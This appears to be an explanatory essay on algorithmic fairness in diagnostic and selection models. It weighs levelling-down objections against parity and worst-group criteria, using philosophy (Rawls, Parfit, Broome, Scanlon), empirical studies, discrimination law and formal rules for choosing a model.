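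Rawls expected such cases to be rare. He thought that if the better-off stand to gain a lot, there will surely be some way to pass part of the gain on to others. A hospital can't transfer correct diagnoses from men to women the way a government can redistribute money. But it could spend the money it saves by diagnosing men better on collecting more informative images of women.

Rawls's difference principle also forbids some changes that help every group, because it requires the available arrangement under which the worst-off do best. Suppose one new model is right for 88% of men and 78% of women, and another is right for 84% of men and 80% of women. Both groups would do better under the first than under the old model, but choosing it over the second would mean accepting lower accuracy for women in exchange for higher accuracy for men.

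This is only an analogy. Rawls meant the principle for society's basic institutions, and he measured people's prospects by goods such as income, wealth and positions of authority. The least advantaged are those with the poorest prospects by that measure, and they may not be the people for whom a diagnostic model works worst. He also avoided calling his principle "maximin", because that is the name of a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

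The analogy is closer than it looks in one respect, because Rawls compared the expectations of typical members of social positions, not of particular people. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that he cared about the total or average benefit to a least advantaged group that includes more than the very worst-off individuals. Under such a rule, a rise in women's average accuracy can count as a gain even if the new model misdiagnoses some women whom the old one diagnosed correctly.

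### How the objection reached machine learning

Computer scientists have sometimes changed Rawls's ideas when adopting them. Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, explain his reasoning clearly, noting that higher pay for surgeons can help the sick if everyone has access to health care. But they define a fair model as one that makes no more systematic errors for any subgroup than for the others. This definition is closer to the parity criterion, because it depends on how groups compare with one another rather than on how well the worst-off group could do.

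The levelling-down objection became prominent in the field with Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that developers usually judge fairness only by the difference between groups, and so are "strict egalitarians by default", whatever they believe. They illustrate this with an imaginary model that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Developers can first make the model flag more Black patients, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. When further false alarms become unacceptable, they can still narrow the gap by making the model flag fewer white patients. This does nothing for Black patients and leaves more cancers undetected among white patients.

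A method that maximises accuracy under a parity rule will often level down because doing so barely reduces accuracy. Suppose a model flags everyone whose estimated risk of cancer is at least 50%. If it also flags Black patients with a 48% risk, it catches about one more cancer for each extra false alarm, so accuracy hardly changes. Once it has flagged all of these patients, it might have to flag patients with a 20% risk, which adds about four false alarms for each cancer caught. Accuracy falls much less if the model instead stops flagging white patients with a 52% risk. For every two such patients, it misses about one cancer and avoids about one false alarm. These count equally towards accuracy, but they obviously aren't equally important to the patient with cancer.

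Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that, for a model with well-calibrated probabilities, the most accurate way to reach parity is to disadvantage the better-served group as well as help the worse-served one. They also ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. In each case, the gap narrowed because the measured rate rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one.

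These toolkit results are not levelling down in Parfit's sense, because the worse-off group gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any loss to the better-off group that isn't needed to help the other. It can be hard to tell from two models' results whether a loss was needed. Calling these methods "strict egalitarian" is also a slight exaggeration, since they still take accuracy into account once they have met the parity rule, whereas a pure egalitarian would see no difference between an accurate model and a useless one if both treated everyone alike.

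The paper gives four reasons to reject levelling down. Levelling down harms people needlessly in areas such as medicine, where accuracy is valuable in its own right. It shows unequal concern and can damage solidarity and stigmatise people. It wastes a chance to deal with long-standing disadvantage, which is the real purpose of equality law. It also conflicts with many theories of justice, including the priority view and pluralist forms of egalitarianism. The first reason applies directly to a hospital that rejects a better model to keep the gap small. The second could also be a reason not to ignore a wide gap, which could make people feel that an institution cares less about them.

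### Evidence that parity methods make groups worse off

The clearest medical evidence comes from *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, many of whom had compared domain generalisation methods a year earlier, trained models on two large collections of American chest X-rays to detect collapsed lungs, fractures or the absence of any abnormal finding. They then compared how well the models performed for patients of different ages, sexes and ethnicities.

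Three of the methods add a penalty for unequal true and false positive rates to the usual training loss. The researchers varied the weight of this penalty, starting from zero, which is the same as ordinary training with equal numbers from each group. A very large weight closed the gaps, but it also substantially lowered the AUC for every group and made the predicted probabilities less reliable. No group had a better overall result at any weight than it had without the penalty. Whenever a group's true positive rate rose, its false positive rate rose too.

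The two criteria would lead a developer to choose different penalty weights. When Zhang and colleagues chose the settings with the highest AUC for the worst-served group, the penalties were small and barely narrowed the gaps. In their study, the penalties closed gaps only by making the models worse. Methods designed to help the worst group, including Group DRO, did no better than balanced training, so the study doesn't show that pursuing the worst-group criterion brings large gains.

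One weakness is that a program extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. In an earlier check of the "no finding" label on one of the two collections, the program scored only 54.3% on a standard measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A model that stopped reproducing the program's mistakes would score worse against these labels. Label errors are unlikely to explain the whole result, since the pattern also appeared for the other conditions, and a penalty strong enough to hide differences between groups will often hide signs of disease too.

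Mittelstadt and colleagues describe similar evidence from a 2022 study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods for computer vision narrowed the gap in true positive rates while lowering the average rate for every group. Zietlow and colleagues also found that none of the published methods they examined had measured error rates on data kept out of training. Since large networks make almost no errors on their training data, the apparent gain in fairness may have come from the models getting worse.

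Parity methods often level down, but this isn't inevitable. Group DRO and DANN closed a gap between age groups in Boston with little loss of AUC, and synthetic X-rays narrowed the gap at Stanford while helping every group. Evidence that one method achieves parity by harming everyone is therefore a reason to look for a better method, because narrowing the gap doesn't always require that harm.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found that standard fairness reports often give only the size of the gap, which can hide a fall in every group's results. They accept that gaps are a useful warning that something may be wrong, but they are concerned about using the gap to decide which model to deploy.

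### Refusing a gain and taking one away

A hospital that keeps its old model because of the gap withholds a benefit from its patients, whereas in Parfit's example someone removes the eyes of people who can see. If taking a benefit away is worse than withholding it, the example may make the parity criterion look more objectionable than it is.

Part of the horror comes from the act, since blinding people violates their rights over their own bodies. In his examples, Parfit sets aside the difference between acts and omissions, and the question of whether an outcome continues the status quo. But the natural disaster involves no act, and a telic egalitarian must still find something good in it. So the objection to the value of equality doesn't depend on the difference between refusing and taking.

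That difference could still matter to what the hospital should do. Suppose one hospital never installs the new model, and another uses it for a year, notices the wider gap and goes back to the old one. The second hospital has taken away a more accurate model that patients in the middle of treatment may have relied on. Yet a patient who first arrives next year has no more claim to the new model at the second hospital than at the first, and both hospitals will miss the same cases of pneumonia from then on. Hospitals also have a duty to care for their patients, so choosing not to use a more accurate model is harder to excuse than a stranger's failure to help.

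Suppose the hospital already uses the new model. If it wouldn't go back to the old one to reduce the gap, it needs some reason other than the gap for refusing to install the new one. That reason might be the cost of switching or uncertainty about whether the measured gains will last. These are good reasons for caution, but they would apply equally if the gap had stayed the same.

Refusing a model for a while is different from refusing it for good. If the hospital examines 500 men and 500 women a month, keeping the old model means 60 more wrong diagnoses each month, 20 of them among women. Suppose it waits six months for a model that is right for 90% of men and 86% of women. Women will have had 120 more wrong diagnoses than under the new model, but the better model will then prevent 40 a month more than the new one would, making up the difference in three months. The hospital could also install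 the new model now and replace it when the better one arrives. Waiting is therefore better for women only if using the new model would delay the better one by more than three months.

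## Reasons to object to a wider gap when every group gains

The argument for ignoring a wider gap depends on two assumptions, that higher accuracy leaves each group better off and that an outcome can't be bad in any respect unless it makes someone's prospects worse. Objectors can dispute the first by arguing that the gap has bad effects that accuracy figures don't measure, or the second by arguing, like Temkin and other pluralists, that unequal service is bad in itself. T. M. Scanlon argues in *When Does Equality Matter?* that an inequality can also be objectionable because of how it arose. Preventing the bad effects is enough to answer an objection based on them, but an objection to the gap itself remains as long as the gap does.

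### Competition for a fixed number of places

A hypothetical training course has 100 places and 200 qualified applicants, half from the city and half from the countryside. A model classifies applicants as qualified or unqualified, and the course fills its places by lottery from those classified as qualified. The model never classifies an unqualified applicant as qualified.

| | Old model | New model |
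|---|---|---|
| Qualified city applicants recognised | 80 | 95 |
| Qualified rural applicants recognised | 60 | 65 |
| Chance of a place once recognised | 71% | 62.5% |
| Places for city applicants | 57 | 59 |
| Places for rural applicants | 43 | 41 |

The new model correctly identifies more qualified people in both groups, yet rural applicants lose about two places to urban applicants. Qualified people filled all 100 places under the old model too, so the change brings no overall benefit.

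The argument needs three premises: places are scarce, everyone in the lottery has the same chance, and the better-served group's recognition rate rises by the larger proportion. If $c$ and $r$ are the recognition rates for city and rural applicants, the rural share of places is

$$\frac{r}{c+r},$$

which falls exactly when the ratio $c/r$ rises. Here it rises from 1.33 to 1.46. A wider difference in percentage points isn't enough, because the ratio can fall at the same time. With the earlier rise from 10% and 5% to 30% and 20%, rural applicants' share of a ten-place course would grow from a third to two fifths.

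The objection is therefore to the claim that the new model serves every group better. Someone who cares only about the worst-off group could accept it, and would reject the new model after counting places instead of correct classifications. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) recommends this kind of change in what is measured, because standard fairness measures compare decisions and ignore their effects on people. Its basic formula calculates each person's benefit using the decision about them and their true condition. In a competition, the relevant decision has to be the offer of a place, since being recognised may be worth less when more rivals are recognised too.

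Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift define positional goods as those whose absolute value to the people who have them depends on those people's place in the distribution. A degree, for instance, helps someone less in getting a job when more of the other candidates have one. Brighouse summarises their paper in *More on Positional Goods* (2004), where he says that levelling down such goods may improve some people's absolute position, and that fair competition may also justify it. When somebody gains, this isn't levelling down in Parfit's sense.

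Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, replies that levelling down creates no extra places. If three good jobs go to the three best-educated people out of ten, shrinking the differences in education without changing the ranking leaves the same three people in the jobs. Equalising education completely would only make employers choose some other way, which might or might not favour those who lost out before. This objection is good where places go to the highest scorers, because a wider gap in accuracy then matters only if it changes the ranking. But the course draws lots, so returning to the old model would give rural applicants two more places.

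Freiman (2014) raises a more practical objection in *Priority and Position*, pointing out that inequality can increase the supply of what people compete for. He imagines a case where levelling down education opens five jobs to less educated people but prevents the creation of six others. Similarly, if better recognition led the course to add six places, rural applicants would be back to 43. A lender who can identify reliable borrowers more easily may well lend more.

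In response, Cass (2023) notes in *Positional Goods and Social Equality* that some shortages last a long time, so growth isn't always available. He also discusses loosening the link between position and reward, for example by making employers ignore qualifications that a job doesn't require. Similarly, the course could interview applicants whom the model rejects, which would help rural applicants while keeping the better model.

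The example also depends on there being no false positives. If the old model let 40 unqualified people into the lottery and the new one let in none, qualified rural applicants would gain from the change, getting 41 places instead of 33. They would also gain if the course had at least 148 places, because most of the people recognised would get a place.

Medical diagnosis is usually different, because correctly diagnosing a man takes nothing away from a woman. But if a specialist can see only 100 patients a month and picks them at random from those a model flags, the calculation is the same as for the course. Brighouse and Swift also treat health as partly positional, because healthier people do better in the competition for jobs. Still, a few more correct pneumonia diagnoses among men will hardly affect women's careers, so this objection gives a hospital little reason to keep a worse model.

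### Equal claims, unequally met

Broome's theory of fairness gives a reason to think the gap is bad in itself. A claim, in his sense, is a duty owed to a particular person, and fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that nobody can tell whether a person was treated fairly without knowing how others fared. If men and women have equally strong claims to a correct diagnosis, a hospital that meets men's claims more fully treats women unfairly, even if they suffer no further harm.

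This argument is complicated by the fact that a diagnosis is either right or wrong. Even if a model were equally accurate for men and women, it would satisfy some patients' claims completely and others' not at all. On Broome's account of lotteries, when there isn't enough of a good for everyone, giving people equal chances partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, though less fully than giving them equal amounts. Equal chances of a correct diagnosis could also partly satisfy it, but the new pneumonia model makes those chances more unequal.

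The diagnoses themselves, however, become more equal, assuming that the model's mistakes about a randomly chosen man and woman are unrelated.

| Who gets a correct diagnosis | Old model (80% and 74%) | New model (88% and 78%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the man | 21% | 19% |
| Only the woman | 15% | 9% |
| Both | 59% | 69% |
| Neither | 5% | 3% |

Under the new model, the two patients receive unequal treatment in 29% of pairs, down from 36%, but the remaining inequality favours men more heavily. Whether the new model is less fair therefore depends on whether fairness concerns chances or results, and both have some weight under Broome's principle.

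A critic can also object that, on this theory, a hospital that diagnosed nobody correctly would be perfectly fair. Broome accepts this implication. He holds that claims should be satisfied and, separately, that they should be satisfied proportionally, and that only the second requirement belongs to fairness. If a doctor can save either one patient or two others, but not all three, saving nobody would be the only completely fair option, but the doctor should still save someone. Piller suggests that fairness can outweigh satisfying claims when less is at stake, as when children would rather miss a family outing than see a sibling's choice prevail. More is at stake in diagnosing pneumonia, so on Broome's theory a hospital can regard the wider gap as unfair and still install the new model.

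Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, think that fairness itself requires satisfying claims as far as possible. In one example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40. Under Broome's principle, paying them 5 and 15 is as fair as paying them 10 and 30, because each gets the same proportion of what he is owed. Wintein and Heilmann object that the smaller payments are unfair to both. Their theory gives priority to meeting claims that don't depend on comparison with others, and then to proportionality. If patients have such a claim to a correct diagnosis, and their chances of getting one measure how far the hospital meets it, the new model is fairer despite its wider gap.

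But it isn't obvious what patients have a claim to. Piller argues that the young have a stronger claim to scarce treatment if everyone has a claim to a reasonably long life, but not if everyone simply has a claim to medical attention. Similarly, patients might have a claim to a correct diagnosis or only to an equal share of the hospital's effort. If they only have a claim to equal effort, a gap caused by breast tissue obscuring part of an X-ray needn't be unfair, but a gap caused by the hospital spending its whole research budget on men would be.

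### Standing as equals

Relational egalitarians think that equality is mainly about how people treat and regard one another. People have reason to object when a society marks them as inferior, and a service that works noticeably worse for one group can create or reinforce the impression that its members are inferior. A wider gap could therefore harm a group even if its results have improved.

Automatic passport gates compare travellers' faces with their photographs. An improved model might cut the failure rate from 4% to 1% for lighter-skinned travellers and from 6% to 4% for darker-skinned ones, which would widen the accuracy gap from two percentage points to three. If equal numbers of each group used the gates, darker-skinned travellers' share of the people sent to the manual desk would rise from 60% to 80%. Fewer of them would be sent there, 40 in every 1,000 instead of 60, but anyone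 watching the queue would see a stronger connection between skin colour and suspicion.

This effect follows the error ratio, so it will appear whenever two groups both gain and the difference in accuracy widens.

Scanlon argues that the levelling-down objection doesn't defeat objections based on stigma, because removing a stigma helps people even if it doesn't make them richer. But the harm depends on prevailing attitudes as well as the size of the gap. Scanlon (2019), in *Precis of why does inequality matter?*, is not troubled that women generally live longer than men, but if men lived longer, he would suspect that they were getting better food or medical care. A gap between left-handed and right-handed travellers would probably be only a nuisance, while one that matched an existing prejudice could be humiliating.

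Elizabeth Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, gives a reason not to treat the gap itself as the problem. She criticises luck egalitarianism, the view that society should compensate people for undeserved bad luck. She imagines a state board sending people cheques with letters telling them they are disabled, untalented or ugly, and argues that such a policy would express pity. Compassion aims to relieve suffering, while pity compares the sufferer with oneself and looks down on her. A hospital could make the same mistake if it described women's bodies as defective inputs for which women deserved compensation.

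Anderson wants a society without oppression, where people relate to one another as equals. According to course notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), her view gives no particular reason to think equal relations need equal resources. Equal relations needn't require equal accuracy either. They depend on whether the worse-served group can complain and get an answer, and whether staff treat a failed match as the machine's mistake or as grounds for suspicion.

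One could object that people draw self-respect from many sources. Freiman, following Rawls and Robert Nozick, notes that athletes, lawyers and philosophers care about different achievements, so a low position in one respect needn't damage a person's overall standing. Cass replies that standing as a citizen is different because it consists in a person's position relative to other citizens, so no amount of growth can give more of it to someone whom society ranks lower. Unlike a hobby, a public border service affects a person's standing as a citizen.

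Still, keeping the old gates would be a poor way to show respect, since it would send 20 more of every 1,000 darker-skinned travellers to the desk. The airport could instead check some travellers at random, so that being sent to the desk would imply less about a traveller. The objection is weaker still in a hospital, because patients rarely see whom a model has misdiagnosed, though publishing results by group could change that.

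### Choices about whose data to collect

Scanlon uses street repairs to illustrate his objection to the origin of an inequality. Suppose a city owes all its residents paved roads but repaves the streets in rich districts more often than in poor ones. The city is wrong to provide more for some people than for others to whom it has the same obligation, even if the standard in the poor districts would be acceptable if everyone had it. He calls the principle behind this objection equal concern. *Why Does Inequality Matter?*, a review of his book of that name, gives another of his examples, in which poor defendants have fewer safeguards against wrongful conviction.

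The corresponding argument about models has these premises:

1. A health service owes accurate diagnosis to all its patients.
2. It or its supplier could have collected enough data on the worse-served group at a reasonable cost.
3. It had no good reason to collect so much more data on other people.

If all three are true, the worse-served group can complain about unequal treatment even though the new model helps it.

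Scanlon compares two gaps in life expectancy to show why a gap's origin matters. At the time of his lecture, American men could expect to live 74.2 years and men in Malawi 37.1. He finds the low figure for Malawi appalling but doubts that the difference matters in itself. Black men in the ten least healthy American counties could expect to live 61 years, compared with 76.4 for white men in the ten healthiest. That gap is much smaller, yet he thinks the inequality matters more, because he assumes that public agencies owe the same duty to everyone they serve and have neglected it towards some.

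A new disease that killed only white men would narrow the American gap in life expectancy but do no good. Scanlon concludes that asking whether levelling down would help is a poor test of whether an inequality is objectionable, because people may be objecting to the treatment that caused the gap. This is a convincing reply to the view that the levelling-down objection refutes every complaint about gaps.

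He also considers whether the complaint is based on equality. If one district has fewer hours of electricity than another, the supplier usually has a stronger reason to give the next hour to the district with less. If it ignores this, its fault is only that it fails to act on the stronger reason, much as the priority view would say. There is often a similar reason to collect more data on the group with less of it. In the earlier example, where the training data had 5,000 younger patients and 100 older ones, adding 1,000 younger patients would lower younger people's error by 0.4 points, while adding 1,000 older patients would lower older people's error by 21 points. Even if only one patient in 50 were older, collecting data on older patients would improve average accuracy slightly more.

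Investigators have to find the source of a gap before blaming anyone for it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, list possible sources, including the outcome that developers chose to predict, the inputs and training sample they used, and differences between groups that arose elsewhere. They argue that the source is easier to find in algorithms than in human decisions, as long as developers keep the training data. An investigator can change the data, retrain the model and see how the gap changes.

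Such a test will sometimes show that the developers are not to blame, as with the chest X-ray models that did worse on women even after training only on women. In other cases, as with the household photographs, changing the mix of training data makes a large difference.

The argument also applies only to someone with an obligation to everyone concerned. A public health service has one, but researchers who release a free dataset from their own hospital may not. But a service that buys a model trained on such data can't pass its obligation on to the researchers, because it chose the model.

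The most serious difficulty is that refusing the new model doesn't undo the neglect. The women whom developers neglected when collecting data would also miss out on four percentage points of accuracy. Their complaint is a better reason to demand new data, with a budget and a deadline, than to keep the old model. Refusal could make sense to put pressure on a supplier who would otherwise do nothing, but then the likely improvement is what justifies it, and the hospital should weigh that improvement against the extra misdiagnoses in the meantime.

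### Users who leave and data that never arrives

A gap can also feed on itself. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service whose users leave more often when it works badly for them. If $\lambda_g^t$ is the expected number of users from group $g$ in round $t$, then

$$\lambda_g^{t+1}=\lambda_g^t\,\nu(R_g^t)+b_g,$$

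where $R_g^t$ is the group's risk under the current model, $\nu$ is the proportion of users who stay at that level of risk, and $b_g$ is the number of newcomers. After each round, the developers retrain the model on the people who are using it. Ordinary training gives a shrinking group less weight, which can raise its risk and drive more of its members away.

Raising every group's accuracy may not stop this. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people join a service each month, and the percentage of each group's users who stay from one month to the next equals the model's accuracy for that group. If the model doesn't change, the number of users in each group settles at 100 divided by the model's error rate for that group.

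| | Old model (80% and 60%) | New model (92% and 66%) |
|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 500 | 1,250 |
| Older users | 250 | 294 |
| Older users' share | 33% | 19% |

The new model keeps more older users than the old one did, but their share of the data falls by almost half. In this simple version, their share falls if and only if the error ratio rises.

The next model could be better or worse for older users. If the same rule works at every age, they benefit from the larger dataset. If the two groups need different rules and a single model can't fit both well, it will favour younger users even more, and older users could lose some of what they had gained. The company may not notice a problem, because its total number of users has doubled.

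Developers can break the cycle by giving the groups equal weight or by paying for more data from older people. Hashimoto and colleagues use a form of distributionally robust optimisation that limits the loss of any sufficiently large group, even if nobody has recorded who belongs to it. The possibility of feedback is a reason to monitor each group's share and accuracy after deploying a model. It is a reason to reject the model only if later versions are likely to leave the worse-served group worse off than it is now and the developers are unlikely to step in.

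A model can lose data about the people it serves badly even when, like hospital patients, they can't leave as easily as app users can. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies decisions that determine which outcomes are observed. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If it calculates true positive rates only from the applicants it accepted, the rate is 100% in every group and the gap always appears to be zero, because the reliable borrowers it rejected are missing from the data.

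Predicting the missing outcomes doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a lender rejects 60% of rural applicants and 20% of city applicants, and its predictions understate repayment among rejected applicants by ten points in both groups. Under the decomposition in Valdrighi and colleagues, the repayment estimate will be six points too low for rural applicants as a whole and two points too low for city applicants. Rural applicants will therefore look four points less reliable, relative to city applicants, than they are.

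A hospital could face the same difficulty if it gives follow-up tests only to patients a model flags. Cases the model misses would then enter the next training set labelled as healthy, and a group with more missed cases would have worse labels. Testing a random sample of the patients the model clears would reveal the errors without a return to a less accurate model.

### What discrimination law compares

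American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice has worse results for one group. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, a claimant alleging disparate impact must first show that a practice selects one group at a substantially lower rate. The employer can respond that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs with less disparity.

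The first stage compares groups under the practice the employer uses, not the old practice with the new one, so a model that is better for everyone can fail it. Suppose all the applicants are qualified, and an employer offers a job to everyone its model classifies as qualified. The old model selects 50% of men and 42% of women, and the new one selects 70% of men and 54% of women. The ratio of women's rate to men's falls from 84% to 77%, so the new model fails the 80% rule.

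The employer would then have a strong defence, because the new model finds more of the qualified people in both groups. The old model counts as a less discriminatory alternative only if it would serve the employer's needs as well, which is doubtful when it misses so many qualified people. The new model is easier to challenge if a third model is available that is about as accurate and has a smaller gap.

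European Union law reaches a similar position through its rules on indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one sex or ethnic origin, for example, at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The practice is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Better diagnosis is a legitimate aim, so a dispute would probably be about whether the hospital needed a model with such a wide gap to improve diagnosis. "Disadvantage" also seems broad enough to include a higher rate of misdiagnosis, whereas American employment cases usually compare rates of selection.

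These rules don't cover every gap in accuracy. The EU's racial equality directive expressly covers healthcare, but the EU's ban on age discrimination applies only to work. An older patient who receives worse diagnoses would have to rely on national law.

The law can also make a gap harder to repair. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college whose applicants need letters from their teachers, some of whom are biased against one racial group. A model needs applicants' race as an input to learn that students from this group do better at college than their letters suggest, and to adjust for it. But using race in this way may count as disparate treatment, as might setting a separate threshold for each group.

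American enforcement against disparate impact has weakened sharply. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give it a low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. Neither step changed Title VII, so in 2026 an employer faces more risk from a private lawsuit than from the federal government. Patients are in a weaker position because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact alone under Title VI of the same act, the main federal law against racial discrimination by organisations with federal funding. The EU's definition of indirect discrimination remains in force, and people can still bring claims under it in national courts.

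## Rules for choosing a model when the criteria conflict

A hospital's choice depends on which models it compares, whichever moral argument it accepts. Suppose it has tested three models on the same patients, half of them younger and half older. Two are the old model and the wide-gap model from the earlier example. The third is a narrow-gap model that a developer has trained since.

| Model | Younger (%) | Older (%) | Average (%) | Gap (points) |
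|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Wide-gap | 92 | 66 | 79 | 26 |
| Narrow-gap | 85 | 72 | 78.5 | 13 |

### Six rules applied to the same models

The next table shows which model each rule selects, first when the hospital has only the old model and the wide-gap model, and then when it has all three.

| Rule | Old or wide-gap | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Wide-gap | Wide-gap |
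| Worst-group criterion | Wide-gap | Narrow-gap |
| Parity criterion | Old | Narrow-gap |
| Priority weighting, with older patients counting double | Wide-gap | Narrow-gap |
| Worst group first, smaller gap as tie-breaker | Wide-gap | Narrow-gap |
| Gap of at most 20 points, then highest average | Old | Narrow-gap |

The narrow-gap model removes the conflict between the worst-group and parity criteria. It also weakens the case for the wide-gap model, which was that every group gains from replacing the old model, because the narrow-gap model also raises accuracy for every group, by 5 points for younger patients and 12 for older ones. Compared with the narrow-gap model, the wide-gap model is right for 70 more of every 1,000 younger patients but 60 fewer of every 1,000 older ones. The levelling-down objection doesn't apply to this choice, because older patients do better under the model with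 the smaller gap. The wide-gap model's remaining advantage is half a point of average accuracy, which disappears if more than 54% of patients are older.

Even a slight priority for the worse-served group changes the result. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* formalises this priority by multiplying the worse-off group's expected benefit by a number above one, then adding the better-off group's. If accuracy is the benefit, the narrow-gap model scores higher when that number is above 7/6. The paper also describes a minimum-threshold rule, which requires every group to reach a set level and ignores inequalities above it. Both new models meet a threshold of 65%, but only the narrow-gap model meets 70%. No model meets 75%, so the hospital would need another rule at that threshold.

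Using the gap as a tie-breaker can reintroduce levelling down. Suppose the hospital could use the wide-gap model for younger patients and the narrow-gap model for older ones, with accuracies of 92% and 72%. Worst-group accuracy would be the same as with the narrow-gap model for everyone, so the tie-breaker would select the latter. Younger patients would then receive 70 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000, with no benefit to older patients. The lexicographic rule of Diana and colleagues avoids this by choosing the tied option with the higher accuracy for the better-served group.

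Exact ties are also rare, so in practice the rule needs a tolerance, and a tolerance can make the comparisons go round in a circle. Suppose the hospital treats worst-group accuracies within one point of each other as tied, and compares these models:

- X is right for 95% and 72% of the two groups.
- Y is right for 85% and 71.2%.
- Z is right for 75% and 70.4%.

Y is preferred to X, and Z to Y, for having a smaller gap, but X is preferred to Z for its higher worst-group accuracy. The hospital can avoid this circle by comparing each model's worst-group accuracy with the highest available, 72%. Only X and Y are within a point of that, and Y has the smaller gap, so the hospital would choose Y.

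A cap on the gap can also require pointless harm. If the hospital had only the old and wide-gap models, it could meet a cap of 20 points by using the old model for a random half of younger patients and the wide-gap model for everyone else. Accuracy would then be 86% for younger patients and 66% for older ones, which is better for both groups than using the old model alone, as the cap seems to favour. But half the younger patients would get a less accurate model than the hospital could give them, just to satisfy the cap.

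All of these rules can go wrong if they are applied to the wrong measure. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* describes a hospital that gives a cancer drug to patients with more than a 50% chance of avoiding serious side effects. Fewer minority patients qualify, because side effects are more common among them. An untreated patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life, while a treated patient loses 0.8 years with side effects and nothing without them. If the hospital equalised treatment rates by treating minority patients with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects, those patients' expected loss would rise from 0.4 years to 0.48.

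### The cost of a gap penalty

Some developers combine accuracy and equality by subtracting a penalty for the gap. Let $B$ and $W$ be best-group and worst-group accuracy, and suppose the two groups are the same size. If each point of gap costs $k$ points of average accuracy, the score is

$$S=\frac{B+W}{2}-k(B-W)=\left(\tfrac12-k\right)B+\left(\tfrac12+k\right)W.$$

If $k$ is below one half, a gain for either group raises the score. Models then rank as they would under priority weighting, with the worse-served group's accuracy counting $(1+2k)/(1-2k)$ times as much as the other's, or three times as much when $k=1/4$. At one half, the score equals $W$, which is the worst-group criterion. Above one half, the coefficient of $B$ is negative, so a gain for the better-served group alone lowers the score.

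The wide-gap model's average is nine points higher than the old model's, and its gap is six points wider. The old model therefore scores higher only if $6k>9$, or $k>1.5$. With a penalty that large, making the model one point worse for younger patients and no better for older ones would raise the score by more than a point.

This happens with any two groups, whatever their sizes. Suppose the better-served group makes up a share $s$ of patients and gains $\Delta_b$ points, while the other group gains a smaller amount $\Delta_w$. The score of the new model is lower than that of the old one only if

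$$k>\frac{s\Delta_b+(1-s)\Delta_w}{\Delta_b-\Delta_w}=s+\frac{\Delta_w}{\Delta_b-\Delta_w}.$$

With unequal group sizes, a gain for the better-served group alone counts as a loss once the penalty $k$ exceeds that group's share $s$. The right-hand side is always larger than $s$ when the worse-served group gains, so any fixed penalty that rules out a model that helps both groups also rewards lowering the better-served group's accuracy. Developers should be especially careful when the better-served group is small. If it makes up 10% of patients, any penalty above 0.1 rewards lowering its accuracy.

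The old model can't beat the narrow-gap model at any penalty, because its average is lower and its gap is wider. The narrow-gap model beats the wide-gap one when $k$ exceeds 1/26, or about 0.04. A hospital that cares about the gap therefore needs only a tiny penalty to select the narrow-gap model here, provided somebody has trained it.

### Progress relative to each group's best

The rules so far treat a point of accuracy as equally meaningful in every group. Han and colleagues, who analyse fairness as bargaining between groups, propose measuring each group's progress as a share of what is possible for it. Let $I_g(f)$ be the amount by which model $f$ lowers group $g$'s risk compared with a baseline that ignores the inputs, and let $f_g^*$ be the best model of the chosen type for that group alone. The relative improvement is

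$$\rho_g(f)=\frac{I_g(f)}{I_g(f_g^*)},$$

and the rule selects the model whose smallest $\rho_g$ is highest.

Suppose guessing is right for 50% of each group, and the best possible accuracy is 95% for younger patients and 75% for older ones. The wide-gap model achieves 93% of the possible improvement for younger patients but only 64% for older ones. The narrow-gap model achieves 78% and 88%, so the rule selects it. If guessing were still right 50% of the time, the rule would select the wide-gap model only if the best possible accuracy were above 98% for younger patients and below 73% for older ones.

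For two groups, this rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from bargaining theory. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- No other available model is better for one group without being worse for the other.
- Swapping the groups' labels makes no difference.
- Changing the units or zero point of a group's loss makes no difference.
- Adding models that leave one group's best possible result unchanged can't harm the other group.

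No rule satisfies all four conditions for every problem with three or more groups, so Han and colleagues use a lexicographic version and weaken the last condition.

A test of the rule used American census data from 2018. The task was to predict the incomes of full-time employees in each of the 50 states from one of four inputs (age, education, marital status or whether the person was the householder). The test compared men with women and white with non-white workers, which gave 400 combinations of state, input and comparison. In 26% of these, one group had more than twice as much room for improvement as the other.

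In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as for white workers. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from any group's own best model, achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but its predictions for white workers were worse than guessing the average income. The relative rule achieved 57% for both groups. In Hawaii, where age was more useful for white workers, minimax regret achieved 78% for them and 24% for non-white workers.

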